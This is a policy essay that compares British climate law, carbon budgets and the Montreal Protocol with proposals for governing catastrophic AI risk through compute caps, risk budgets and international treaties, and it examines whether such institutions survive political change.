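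The Climate Change Act makes a British minister responsible for British emissions, but most of the danger from AI comes from companies outside ministers' control. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Chinese developers increasingly let anyone download their models, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

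The Act never gave Britain control over most of the danger from climate change either, and Parliament passed it partly to set an example. But even a small cut in emissions reduces warming slightly. A British target for AI risk might achieve almost nothing if foreign developers ignored it, because a single failure abroad could cause a catastrophe. The objection to a national target is therefore strong, even if somebody found a way to measure the risk.

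It is weaker against regulation, because foreign companies want British customers. In the June debate, Lord Black said that Google had agreed to give publishers more control over their work worldwide after Britain's competition authority imposed rules on its search engine. Baroness Lloyd said that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of AISI's findings, although AISI had no power to compel them. However, Smakman and Davies warn that regulators in small markets usually end up following those in large ones. British rules would also do little about a model that an American company uses only internally.

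People who want to copy the Act tend to overlook a part of it that offers a better answer. As well as cutting emissions, the government must assess every five years how climate change threatens the UK and publish a programme for dealing with the threats. The Climate Change Committee also reports to Parliament on this work. Britain has to prepare for floods and heatwaves regardless of who caused the warming.

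An AI version would assess whether hospitals, banks and power networks could keep running through a cyberattack carried out by AI agents. The astronomer Lord Rees told the June debate that a breakdown of connected networks worried him more than a takeover by superintelligent machines, because the damage could spread around the world. Ministers can act on this risk without authority over a laboratory in California. They could extend the stress tests that banks already face to other essential services, and an independent committee could report the results to Parliament.

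Preparation is also the less successful half of the Climate Change Act. It has no equivalent of the carbon budgets, and the Committee has repeatedly found progress too slow. Preparation would offer little protection against an AI system that nobody could contain, so Britain would still need agreements with the countries where developers work. The business committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to secure a global convention on AI safety. An independent committee could report to Parliament each year on what ministers had done to secure a treaty, though no domestic law can deliver one.

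## Carbon budgets, computing limits and risk budgets

Climate policy can have a target like net zero because scientists can convert a temperature limit into tonnes of emissions. A British AI law could not have a similar target, because nobody can measure the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe. People who want an equivalent for AI have proposed limiting either the compute used to train a model or the probability of catastrophe itself.

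### From a temperature to a number of tonnes

The warming that carbon dioxide causes is almost proportional to the total amount people have ever emitted. This is partly luck, because opposing effects roughly cancel out. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the oceans also absorb a smaller share of the carbon and the heat as the total grows. A tonne emitted in 1950 therefore causes about as much warming as a tonne emitted in 2030.

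This makes it possible to calculate the remaining carbon budget:

**budget = (warming limit − warming so far − expected warming from other gases) ÷ warming per tonne**

Forster and colleagues start with average human-caused warming of 1.24°C for the decade from 2016 to 2025. They expect methane, other gases and changes in air pollution to add another 0.10°C. A 1.5°C limit therefore leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide. Their central estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by 0.45°C, so the remaining budget is about 360 billion tonnes.

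That total runs from the middle of the decade. People emitted 213 billion tonnes between then and the end of 2025, and natural feedbacks such as thawing permafrost use up about 7 billion more, which leaves roughly 140 billion tonnes. The published figure is 130 billion, and the difference is presumably due to rounding.

The 130 billion tonnes gives only an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, because the warming per tonne could be higher or lower than 0.45°C. Anyone who wants better odds has to accept a smaller budget:

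| Chance of staying below the limit | 1.5°C | 1.7°C | 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 210 | 650 | 1,310 |
| 50% | 130 | 500 | 1,050 |
| 67% | 80 | 390 | 860 |
| 83% | 30 | 300 | 690 |
| 90% | 10 | 250 | 600 |

*Billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2026, from Forster and colleagues.*

At the 2025 rate of about 42 billion tonnes a year, people would use up the budget for a 90% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C in three months, and the budget for a 67% chance of limiting it to 2°C in about 20 years. Climate science can't determine which budget a government should use. A government that picks a budget with a 50% chance of success should say that it is accepting an even chance of exceeding its temperature limit.

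### How solid is the number?

The probabilities in the table cover only uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The figures also assume that the world roughly halves its methane emissions and cuts nitrous oxide emissions by a fifth between 2020 and 2050. Depending on what happens to other greenhouse gases, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, a difference that exceeds the central budget for 1.5°C. When Forster and colleagues included more of the uncertainties, some budgets for low temperature limits and high odds of staying within them fell below zero, meaning that the world may already have emitted too much.

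The estimate also changes for reasons other than the year's emissions. The IPCC's figure for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C was 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. It has since fallen by about 370 billion, but emissions account for only about 250 billion of that. Researchers cut most of the rest because they concluded that cleaner air would unmask more warming than they had thought. In the latest update, according to Climate Change Tracker, the budget stayed at 130 billion tonnes despite another year of emissions, because estimated warming had risen less than expected.

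Even estimates of past emissions change. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) notes that the latest estimates of fossil emissions are about 0.3 billion tonnes a year higher than the previous edition's, largely because new research found that cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide than scientists had thought.

These revisions are large for a budget that governments use as a guide, but each has a known cause that anyone can check. Few people doubt that there is a limit, or that emitting less leaves more of the budget.

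The method relies on four things. Emissions share a common unit, so people can add them up. Scientists know roughly how much harm each unit does. Governments can measure the total well enough to see whether it is falling. And people have substitutes for fossil fuels; without them, a cap would mean giving up electricity and transport. The Global Carbon Project estimates that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in energy demand.

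The formula doesn't say how to divide the tonnes between countries, so national caps such as Britain's remain political choices.

### Compute as the tonne of AI

Compute looks like the best candidate for a similar unit in AI. Developers can count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic, and before a training run starts they know roughly how many it will need. Very large runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. More compute has also generally produced more capable models.

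Several laws already use compute to decide which models need extra attention, and some campaigners want an outright ban above a certain level:

| Training compute | Status | What happens above the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU guidelines | The model probably counts as general-purpose, which brings basic duties |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Proposed treaty | Ban |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU law | The EU presumes a "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties |
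| 10²⁶ FLOP | California law | The developer must publish safety information and report serious incidents |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Proposed cap | Ban |

None of the computing thresholds set in law limits how much computing a company can use. In Europe, a company that crosses 10²⁵ FLOP can continue training but must follow more rules, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million.

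The EU uses compute as a first filter and allows for mistakes in both directions. A developer above 10²⁵ FLOP can try to show that its model isn't dangerous, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). To count at the lower threshold, a model must also be able to produce language, images or audio (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* adds that a model built only to transcribe speech doesn't count, however much compute went into it. These exceptions are sensible, but carbon budgets have no equivalent, so a power company can't escape a cap by arguing that its emissions are unusually harmless.

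The thresholds have also been hard to set. Bird & Bird report that the EU raised the lower one tenfold, from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP, between the draft guidelines and the final version.

Two proposals from 2025 would ban AI training runs above limits that differ by a factor of a thousand. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, suggests a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and a second limit on how fast a finished model may run. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who think superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, drafted a treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Climate scientists who disagree about how much warming is acceptable can still use the same formula to convert their answers into tonnes of emissions. No such formula exists for AI, so each proposal relies on its authors' judgement of where the danger begins.

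### A cap that has to keep falling

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Suppose governments cap training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP and efficiency triples every year. After two years, a developer who obeys the cap can build a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. The same cap then allows nine times as much effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods.

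To keep effective compute constant, governments would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. The cap would fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two and 4 × 10²² after five. The last figure is below the EU's threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose.

Tripling is close to the best-known estimate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. Their range was 5 to 14 months, which makes a big difference to the policy:

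| Time for the required compute to halve | Yearly gain in efficiency | What a fixed cap allows after two years | Yearly cut needed to hold level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times as much | 45% |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times as much | 65% |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 28 times as much | 81% |

The data end in 2023, so the rate today could be quite different. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a different method and estimated a somewhat higher rate. A strict cap might slow these gains, since researchers need compute to test new ideas, but nobody knows by how much.

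A falling cap would also become harder to enforce. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes roughly 3,200 of Nvidia's H100 chips about three months, assuming they run at 40% of their top speed. An inspector could find that many chips in a data centre. Five years later, under the tripling assumption, a run just over the cap would need only about 13 chips for the same three months. The draft treaty deals with this by restricting research into more efficient training as well as training itself. That follows from the cap, but it would mean policing what scientists study and publish, which no climate law has to do.

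The argument over the EU's 10²⁵ threshold shows that people can mean opposite things when they call a threshold "out of date". Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms, and that Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising it. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, according to ITM (2025), a German institute for technology law. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still had not committed to doing so in April 2026, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

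Raising the compute threshold makes sense if regulators want to cover only the few most advanced models. If they want to cover every model with a certain level of ability, they should lower it, because developers now need less compute to reach that level. Regulators have to choose between these goals before they can judge whether a threshold is too low or too high.

### What compute leaves out

Carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from one large source or a thousand small ones, but the effect of compute depends on how it is divided. A hundred training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP use as much compute as one run of 10²⁷, but the single large model would probably be far more capable than any of the hundred. A national compute budget shared among companies would therefore miss the main worry, which is a single very capable model. It would also count weather forecasts and film effects unless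 someone excluded them. This is why the proposals limit individual runs rather than total compute.

Training compute is also a poor guide to how capable a model will become after training. A company can make a finished model more capable by giving it longer to work on each problem, running many copies together or connecting it to other software. Developers can also give a small model some of a large model's ability, at a fraction of the cost, by training it on the large model's answers. A specialised model for designing proteins may need relatively little compute and still help someone make a dangerous virus.

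Training compute also doesn't measure how carefully the developer worked. Grey and Segerie sort AI risks by cause: misuse, systems that pursue the wrong goals, and harm that builds up as a whole society comes to depend on AI. Two models with identical training compute could differ greatly on all three. One might have strong safeguards and close supervision, while anyone could download the other and remove its safeguards.

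Compute is still useful for deciding which of thousands of models to test, because a rough measure that is available before training begins is much better than none. But a compute threshold is a weak limit on danger, and it gets weaker each year that it stays the same.

### Who would check an international cap?

A compute cap in one country would mostly push large training runs elsewhere, so the serious proposals are international. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from five agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls. It concludes that an AI agreement would need ways to verify compliance, reasons for countries to join, and the ability to adapt to new technology.

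The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty, which has no inspectors, and then ran a large secret weapons programme that came to light only when defectors described it. The chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and also offers members help with the peaceful uses of chemistry. Inspections can also stop, as they did when Russia halted American inspections of its nuclear forces in 2022. Russia suspended its part in the New START treaty the next year. Both countries said they would respect the treaty's limits on warheads, but neither could confirm as easily that the other was doing so.

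Secrecy would be a problem for AI too. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected one plan for verifying the biological weapons treaty because inspectors might learn commercial secrets. AI companies would probably object even more strongly, because their training methods are among their most valuable assets. Inspectors could reduce this problem by counting chips and checking how long they ran, without looking at the model.

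Governments are still some way from adopting such limits. Finland and Norway lead a proposal, which 20 other countries have signed, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU supports the proposal, but the United States opposes international rules, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Monitoring would have to come before a cap, because a cap that nobody can check would mostly restrain honest countries.

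### A budget for the chance of catastrophe

A risk budget would skip the proxy and limit the total probability of catastrophe that a period, a country or a group of developers may create. If the risks are independent, so that one doesn't make another more or less likely, the total is:

**total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…**

Each bracket is the chance of getting through one risk safely. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance of getting through all of them, and 1 minus that product is the chance that at least one goes wrong.

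Small yearly risks build up. A risk of 0.1% a year becomes about 9.5% over a century (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). Keeping the century's risk to 1% would require a yearly risk of about 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

The philosopher Toby Ord comes close to this idea in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, or about 0.18% a year, which is 18 times the allowance above. Ord calls this level of risk unsustainable and argues that humanity has to reach "existential security", where the risk is low and stays low. Even a steady risk of 1% per century would add up to 63% over a hundred centuries. But Ord sets a goal for humanity as a whole and doesn't divide an allowance among countries or companies, as carbon budgets do.

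Somebody proposed this in an online discussion in about 2016, under the name "existential risk emissions". Each person alive would start with an allowance of 10⁻¹⁵, a one in a million billion chance of destroying the world. Together, these allowances would total about one chance in 130,000. Anyone building an AI system would have to give it part of an allowance, and each time the system acted, it would subtract its best estimate of the risk it had created.

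A critic replied that nobody could measure such tiny probabilities, especially when the danger comes from conflict between people. The proposer answered that an upper bound would be enough. An engineer who knows how often a component fails can work out how many backups are needed to stay within the limit. This works for random hardware faults but doesn't help much with the risk that an AI system has goals its makers never intended.

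The critic's better point was that a risk budget refills. Someone who survives a round of Russian roulette has lost nothing, and still has a whole future at stake in the next round. Carbon is different because last year's emissions are still in the air. If a country runs a 0.5% risk this decade and nothing happens, that risk doesn't affect how dangerous the next decade will be. A yearly limit on risk therefore makes more sense than a lifetime allowance.

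The two also argued about adding probabilities. If someone pulls the trigger of a six-chamber revolver holding one bullet seven times, spinning the cylinder before each pull, adding one-sixth for each pull gives 117%, but the true chance of dying is 72%. The proposer was right that the difference hardly matters when the probabilities are tiny.

The critic then asked why anyone needs a budget when people could simply weigh the benefits of each action against its risks. The proposer replied with the example of a project that has a one in a thousand chance of destroying the world and would make its owner immensely rich. A thousand people might each think the gamble worthwhile, and if they all took it, the chance of disaster would be about 63%. Carbon budgets address the same problem, because each emitter gets all the benefit of emitting and bears a tiny share of the harm. A limit on the total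 risk is a reasonable response, provided somebody can measure how much each person adds.

### Can anyone meter a probability?

Some scholars think that risks like these can't be given meaningful probabilities. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King argue that giving odds for a nuclear war or a takeover by robots misleads people, and that we can only tell stories about such events. Phillips-Robins (2022) disagrees in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, arguing that people who say they can't put a number on the chance of a terrorist attack still take the subway to work, so they must think the chance is small. Governments can't avoid such judgments either, because doing nothing about a risk is also a decision about how much it matters.

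This is a good answer for an official deciding whether to fund vaccines, who can act on a personal estimate. But a legal limit needs a number that the regulator, the company and a judge can all accept. If a developer puts the risk of its new model at one in 100,000 and its critics say one in 100, the limit can't settle whether the model is allowed, and the developer has an incentive to choose the lower figure. AI experts' risk estimates differ by at least that much. Phillips-Robins relies less on numbers, and recommends that agencies also explain their reasoning in words when an estimate involves a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

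Risk limits work in some industries. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would bring down an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers can show this by testing parts until they break, and regulators can compare the calculated failure rate with the record of millions of flights. There is no such record for human extinction, and an AI developer can't test a model to the point of causing it.

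The formula also assumes that the risks are independent. Suppose ten companies each create a 1% risk. The total is 9.6% if the risks are independent, but only 1% if all ten companies copy the same flawed safety method and would fail in exactly the same circumstances. The total can never be more than the sum of the risks, 10%, so a cautious regulator could add them up and ignore how they are connected.

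But that works only if each 1% is right. Companies that share a safety method may also share a blind spot, so their estimates could all be too low. If each company's true risk were 5% and the risks were independent, the total would be 40%. Companies also affect each other. Grey and Segerie describe competition as an amplifier that makes every kind of AI risk more likely, because firms rush to release systems before testing them properly. One company's decision to hurry can therefore raise the other nine companies' risks, and it is unclear whose budget the increase should count against.

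Risk estimates are still useful. A regulator could ask a developer how much a safeguard lowers the risk, or compare two ways of releasing the same model. The regulator would only need to know which option is safer and very roughly by how much.

### Would permits help?

Many carbon caps allow trading. A government issues permits for a fixed number of tonnes, and a factory that can cut its emissions cheaply sells its spare permits to one that can't. The total stays the same and the cuts cost less. This works because a tonne has the same effect on the climate whichever factory emits it.

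How training compute is divided among companies matters a great deal. If companies could trade compute permits, the richest could buy enough for one enormous run, which the cap was supposed to prevent. A government could combine trading with a limit on each run, but the limit would then provide most of the safety benefit. Permits for risk would be worse, because a company could profit by underestimating the danger it poses and selling the permits it claimed not to need.

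### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of a worldwide cap that succeeded. It limits the gases that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in fridges and spray cans. Forster and colleagues note that emissions of these gases have fallen substantially since the 1990s, though the decline has stalled in the past decade.

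The treaty had a usable unit of measurement because governments could weight each gas by how much ozone it destroys. A small number of chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and they could develop substitutes to sell. Richer countries paid for poorer ones to switch, and members restricted trade in the gases with non-members. Eventually every country in the UN joined.

Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on gases it already covers without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty, if necessary by a two-thirds vote. The original deal would only have halved CFC use, but within five years governments had agreed that richer countries would stop producing CFCs by 1996. A compute cap would need a rule like this even more, since it might have to fall by two-thirds every year.

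Some of the other conditions could hold for AI. Few companies make the most advanced chips, and the countries that control the supply could refuse to sell to anyone who won't accept inspections. But AI has no equivalent of the replacement gases. Most people didn't care which chemical cooled their fridge, so nobody gained much by cheating. A developer who respected a compute cap would have a weaker model than one who ignored it, and the stronger model could be worth billions of dollars or a military advantage.

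Cheating on CFCs is also hard to conceal. In 2018 scientists reported that air samples showed emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon dropped. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the air for other countries to detect. A large data centre uses a conspicuous amount of electricity, but every improvement in efficiency makes a forbidden run smaller and harder to find.

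## Whether these institutions survive a change of politics

A cap that takes decades to work has to outlast the government that agreed to it. Britain's seventh carbon budget doesn't begin until 2038, after at least two more general elections. The IPCC's current cycle began under President Biden and should end after President Trump has left office. Since 2025, one of the two parties that created the Climate Change Act has stopped supporting it, and the United States has withdrawn from the IPCC.

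### How Britain's parties came to agree

In early 2005 two Friends of the Earth campaigners, Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, drafted a climate bill because they thought the government's plan was inadequate. Their draft already had five-year carbon budgets. Carbon Brief recounts that senior backbenchers from the three main parties, including the Conservative John Gummer, introduced it in July. The Big Ask, the campaign for the bill, won the support of 412 MPs and more than 100 organisations.

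The Labour government still saw no need for a law. That changed after David Cameron became Conservative leader in December 2005 and took up climate change to improve the party's image. In September 2006 Cameron backed the campaign and published a rival bill. The next month he asked Tony Blair in the Commons whether the government would introduce a bill.

A former aide to David Miliband, then environment secretary, remembers him saying that Labour could not be the only major party against the bill. Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government, a think tank, believes Cameron's enthusiasm also helped Miliband persuade a sceptical Gordon Brown at the Treasury. The government announced a bill that November, and in October 2008 the Commons passed it by 465 votes to five.

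Competition between the two parties did much to create the consensus, because each feared looking less green than the other. Such support can disappear when the competition changes.

### How the agreement broke down

In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act and offered nothing to replace it. Reform UK, a right-wing populist party then leading the polls, had already promised to "ditch net-zero". Cameron had been trying to win voters who cared about the environment, while Badenoch was probably trying to win back voters from Reform.

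Some Conservatives had to reverse their positions quickly. Claire Coutinho attacked the Act at the party's 2025 conference, 18 months after writing, as energy secretary, of an "unwavering commitment" to emissions targets. In November 2025, according to Parallel Parliament, an MP read out a passage from the website of Andrew Bowie, a Conservative spokesman, that expressed pride in the Act. Bowie replied that the party would scrap it because "the cost to the British people is far too high".

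The vote on the seventh budget, on 24 June 2026, shows how completely the parties had divided. The figures for 2026 come from TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026):

| Party | 2008 Act: for | 2008 Act: against | 2026 budget: for | 2026 budget: against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 263 | 0 | 264 | 0 |
| Conservative | 131 | 5 | 0 | 85 |
| Liberal Democrat | 52 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
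| Reform UK | – | – | 0 | 6 |

Including the smaller parties' votes, the budget passed by 329 to 93. No Conservative voted for it, though an MP could support the Act and still think this budget too strict.

The House of Lords had approved the budget the day before, but only after voting 61 to 60 to add a statement of regret about its effects. The statement has no legal force. UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) lists one Conservative who voted against adding it, Lord Deben (formerly John Gummer), who had helped to introduce the original bill in 2005 and later chaired the Climate Change Committee.

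The Conservatives then planned to put repeal itself to the Commons. UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) lists a motion in Bowie's name for 2 September. This procedure gives an MP ten minutes to argue for a new bill before the House decides whether the MP may introduce it. The House apparently never made that decision, since TheyWorkForYou's *Decisions in House of Commons (2026)* (2026) includes motions of this type on 1, 8 and 9 September but none on the 2nd.

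Sir Christopher Chope, a Conservative backbencher, already had a bill to repeal the Act before the House in June (UK Parliament, *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill*, 2026), and UK Parliament listed a bill with the same title on 3 September. It is a presentation bill, which an MP can introduce without a debate or a vote. Such bills rarely become law without the government's help, and Labour holds 403 of the 650 seats. The Act is safe until the next election, due by August 2029, but its survival after that depends on who wins.

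### The case for repeal

The Conservatives' main argument is cost. The *Climate Change Act special Brief* (2025), which sets out the case for repeal, says Britain has the highest electricity prices in the world and has become "a warning, not an example". The Lords' statement of regret added that the seventh budget would drive industry abroad, keep a carbon tax that makes households poorer, and require people to eat less meat and dairy.

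Defenders reply that gas is the main reason for high bills. Jim Watson, an energy researcher at University College London, told Carbon Brief that climate policies do cost money but did not cause most of the recent price shock. The Climate Change Committee puts the net cost of reaching net zero at about £70 per person per year. Repeal would not remove every climate cost from bills, because a separate law and long-term contracts guarantee the wind farms' prices.

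Katie White, an energy minister, opened the June debate by telling MPs that the benefits of continuing towards net zero significantly outweighed those of abandoning it (Westminster Brief, 2026). The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official economic forecaster, has estimated that 3°C of warming could shrink the economy by 8% by the early 2070s.

That estimate is of limited use to the government because Britain produces only about 1% of the world's emissions, so cutting them to zero would prevent only a small part of the damage. The comparison works only if British action makes other countries more likely to act, which Badenoch doubts. Carbon Brief answers that countries with net zero targets produce about three-quarters of global emissions, and that countries with shares of 1% or less together produce a third. This is a good reply to the claim that Britain is acting alone, though many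 of the countries with targets have no credible plan to meet them.

Smeeton, in *Analysis*, points out that employment in the production sector fell from 8.6 million in 1970 to 3.9 million in 2002, before the Act existed, so the Act didn't start the decline. It could still have made things harder for the remaining factories, but figures that stop in 2002 can't show whether it did.

The second argument is about accountability. The brief criticises campaigners for using the Act to challenge the HS2 railway, a third runway at Heathrow and the government's road-building strategy in court, and promises that repeal would "regain control". The Supreme Court upheld the government's Heathrow policy in December 2020, but that was two and a half years after MPs had approved it, and such delays do harm even when the campaigners lose.

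The claim that the Act hands power to unelected experts is weaker. Parliament created an advisory committee, and ministers choose the policies and often ignore its advice. In Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Andrew Bowie contributions to the Climate and Nature Bill 2024-26*, Bowie objects to a different bill because it would have made a minister act "as directed by an unelected body". That would have been a fair objection to the more powerful committee Cameron wanted.

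Repealers have a stronger point about how Britain adopted net zero. In June 2019 the Commons agreed to the target after debating it for about 90 minutes, without a formal vote. The parties agreed so fully that MPs barely discussed who would pay, and many voters first heard the argument about costs from people who wanted to abandon the target.

### The United States leaves the IPCC

A government can withdraw from the IPCC more easily than it can repeal an Act of Parliament. In February 2025 the Trump administration stopped American officials from attending the IPCC's meeting in Hangzhou. NASA also ended a contract for staff supporting the working group on emissions cuts, whose co-chair, Katherine Calvin, was then NASA's chief scientist. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention.

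For the US government, leaving the IPCC mainly means no longer paying or taking part. Membership is open to any country in the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, so a later president could send a delegation back without asking the Senate to approve a treaty.

The IPCC relies on voluntary contributions, and the United States had long been one of its largest donors. When Trump withheld funds during his first term, Britain and France were among the countries that offered more. By October 2026 the panel was short of money again. It is hard to say how much of the shortfall the United States caused, since governments were also failing to agree on a budget.

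American scientists have mostly been able to stay involved in the IPCC. Observer organisations can nominate authors, as governments do, so a group of American universities put scientists forward for the seventh assessment when their government would not. The IPCC's trust fund doesn't pay for their travel, so they have to find the money elsewhere.

The United States' withdrawal has not stopped the IPCC's seventh assessment cycle, and the long argument over the cycle's timetable is mostly between other countries. The damage may come later, when governments meet to approve the report summaries. American delegates were among the most active in the last round, so governments could agree on the next summaries more quickly without them. But the United States will not have approved those summaries, which leaves its government free to dispute the findings.

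### What protects an institution

After taking office in September 2013, Tony Abbott's government in Australia tried to close two climate bodies. The Climate Commission, which explained the science to the public, was not established by law, and the government abolished it within days. Its former members raised donations and continued as a charity. The Climate Change Authority, an adviser somewhat like Britain's Climate Change Committee, was established by law, so Abbott needed the Senate's consent to abolish it. He never got it, and the Authority survived with far fewer staff.

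A statute makes a body slower to abolish, but it does less to protect the body's budget or influence. The delay is shorter in Britain than it was in Australia, because a government with a Commons majority can usually get its bills through the Lords eventually.

Courts can't prevent repeal either. British judges can rule that a minister has broken the Act, and have done so twice over the plans for the sixth budget, but they can't strike down a new Act that repeals it. Estelle Dehon, a climate barrister, told Carbon Brief that repeal without a similar replacement would breach the UK's obligations under the climate treaties and human rights law. Britain's trade agreement with the European Union also includes rules against weakening climate protection. These obligations make repeal harder, but Parliament could still do it.

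Business support is probably a stronger defence. Companies that have invested in wind farms or battery factories lose money if the policy changes, and Murray reports in *'A reckless decision'* that business groups joined environmental ones in condemning Badenoch's pledge. This protection takes years to develop, because few companies have invested in response to a new law.

Criticism from other parties protects these institutions much less. Holder's *'We urge you to think again'* describes an appeal to Badenoch from 124 MPs and peers, all from Labour, the Liberal Democrats, the Greens and the Scottish National Party. Theresa May's description of repeal as a "retrograde step" was more awkward because she was the Conservative prime minister who adopted net zero, but it didn't change the policy. Public opinion also offers some protection. An MP quoted by Westminster Brief put support for renewable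 energy at 81%, although people can like wind farms without caring about a law on carbon budgets.

Governments can also weaken a law without repealing it. New Zealand's parliament passed its version of the British Act in 2019 by 119 votes to 1. In 2025 a new government lowered the target for reducing methane emissions, most of which come from farming. Governments may be more likely to weaken such laws than to repeal them, and weakening them attracts less attention.

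### Would a new panel inherit the hostility?

Supporters of action on catastrophic risks disagree about whether an international panel would help or hurt. Sceptics worry that a populist politician could use a panel like the IPCC as a target, because many voters now resent scientific authorities and international bodies. They don't claim that the IPCC itself made climate change a partisan issue. If the hardest part of reducing these risks is winning broad support for difficult measures, such as slowing AI development, then making the issue look like climate change could be a serious mistake.

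Defenders see the IPCC as a victim of polarisation and argue that the fight over climate policy would have been just as fierce without it. They also point to the UN's biodiversity panel, founded in 2012, which has a similar structure and has not faced serious accusations of dividing people. Sceptics answer that biodiversity is a poor test because hardly anyone in American national politics cares about it, so nobody had a reason to attack the panel.

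Trump's order of January 2026 is awkward for both sides because it also withdrew the United States from the biodiversity panel, even though that panel had stayed out of the news. But the order named 66 organisations, many of them unrelated to the environment, so it is stronger evidence about the administration's view of international bodies than about panels modelled on the IPCC. The biodiversity panel also lost a member without becoming a campaign issue, which is a smaller harm than the one the sceptics fear.

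Opponents will probably use the comparison, since at least one already has. An opinion article published by Fox News attacked Eric Schmidt's proposal for an "IPCC for AI" by complaining that the IPCC chooses its authors opaquely, lets politicians shape its reports and exaggerates the dangers of climate change. But the article also argued that China would put itself first, that Europe treats American technology firms as a source of fines, and that no committee can know enough to guide a fast-changing industry. These last three objections apply to any international body for AI, whatever its model.

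The UN AI Panel is a better test than the biodiversity panel, since AI matters a great deal to American politicians. Governments do not approve the AI panel's text, so one of the article's main complaints does not apply to it, but the United States still voted against appointing its members. Avoiding the IPCC's structure is therefore unlikely to win over a government that objects to international oversight in general. Avoiding the label "IPCC for AI" has no drawback and might still help a little with voters.

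### Do AI and pandemics have the support the Act had?

British support for testing AI models has survived one change of government. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and Labour kept it. In a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), a speaker praised the institute but complained that Labour had stalled on its promise of binding rules for the most powerful models. By July 2026 ministers were instead promising a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The parties agree on studying the danger, which is easier than agreeing on limits.

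A campaign for limits on AI has begun much as the Big Ask did. ControlAI drafted a bill on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports. Before the bill was ready, an MP said in PoliticsHome that it would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and seek a worldwide ban.

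In 2005 the climate bill was also a campaigners' draft with little chance of becoming law. It passed because an opposition leader thought it would win votes and the government feared being outdone. An AI bill could succeed in the same way if enough voters come to fear AI, but so far the main parties show little sign of competing to be the strictest. It would also face a difficulty that the climate bill largely escaped, because ministers are counting on the AI industry for growth.

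In the United States, a new president can revoke rules that were set by executive order rather than by law. President Biden set reporting rules for developers of powerful AI models in an executive order in 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Political consensus on pandemic policy has been weakening. In March 2021 Boris Johnson, then the Conservative prime minister, joined other leaders in calling for a pandemic treaty. By 2024 Conservative ministers were objecting to terms that might oblige Britain to give up some of its vaccines, and Nigel Farage, soon to lead Reform again, was campaigning against the WHO. The United States left the WHO in January 2026. Much of the anger is about lockdowns and vaccine rules, so a law that dealt only with laboratory safety, stockpiles and early detection might still attract votes from both sides. Giving an international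 body any say over domestic restrictions would almost certainly lose that cross-party support.
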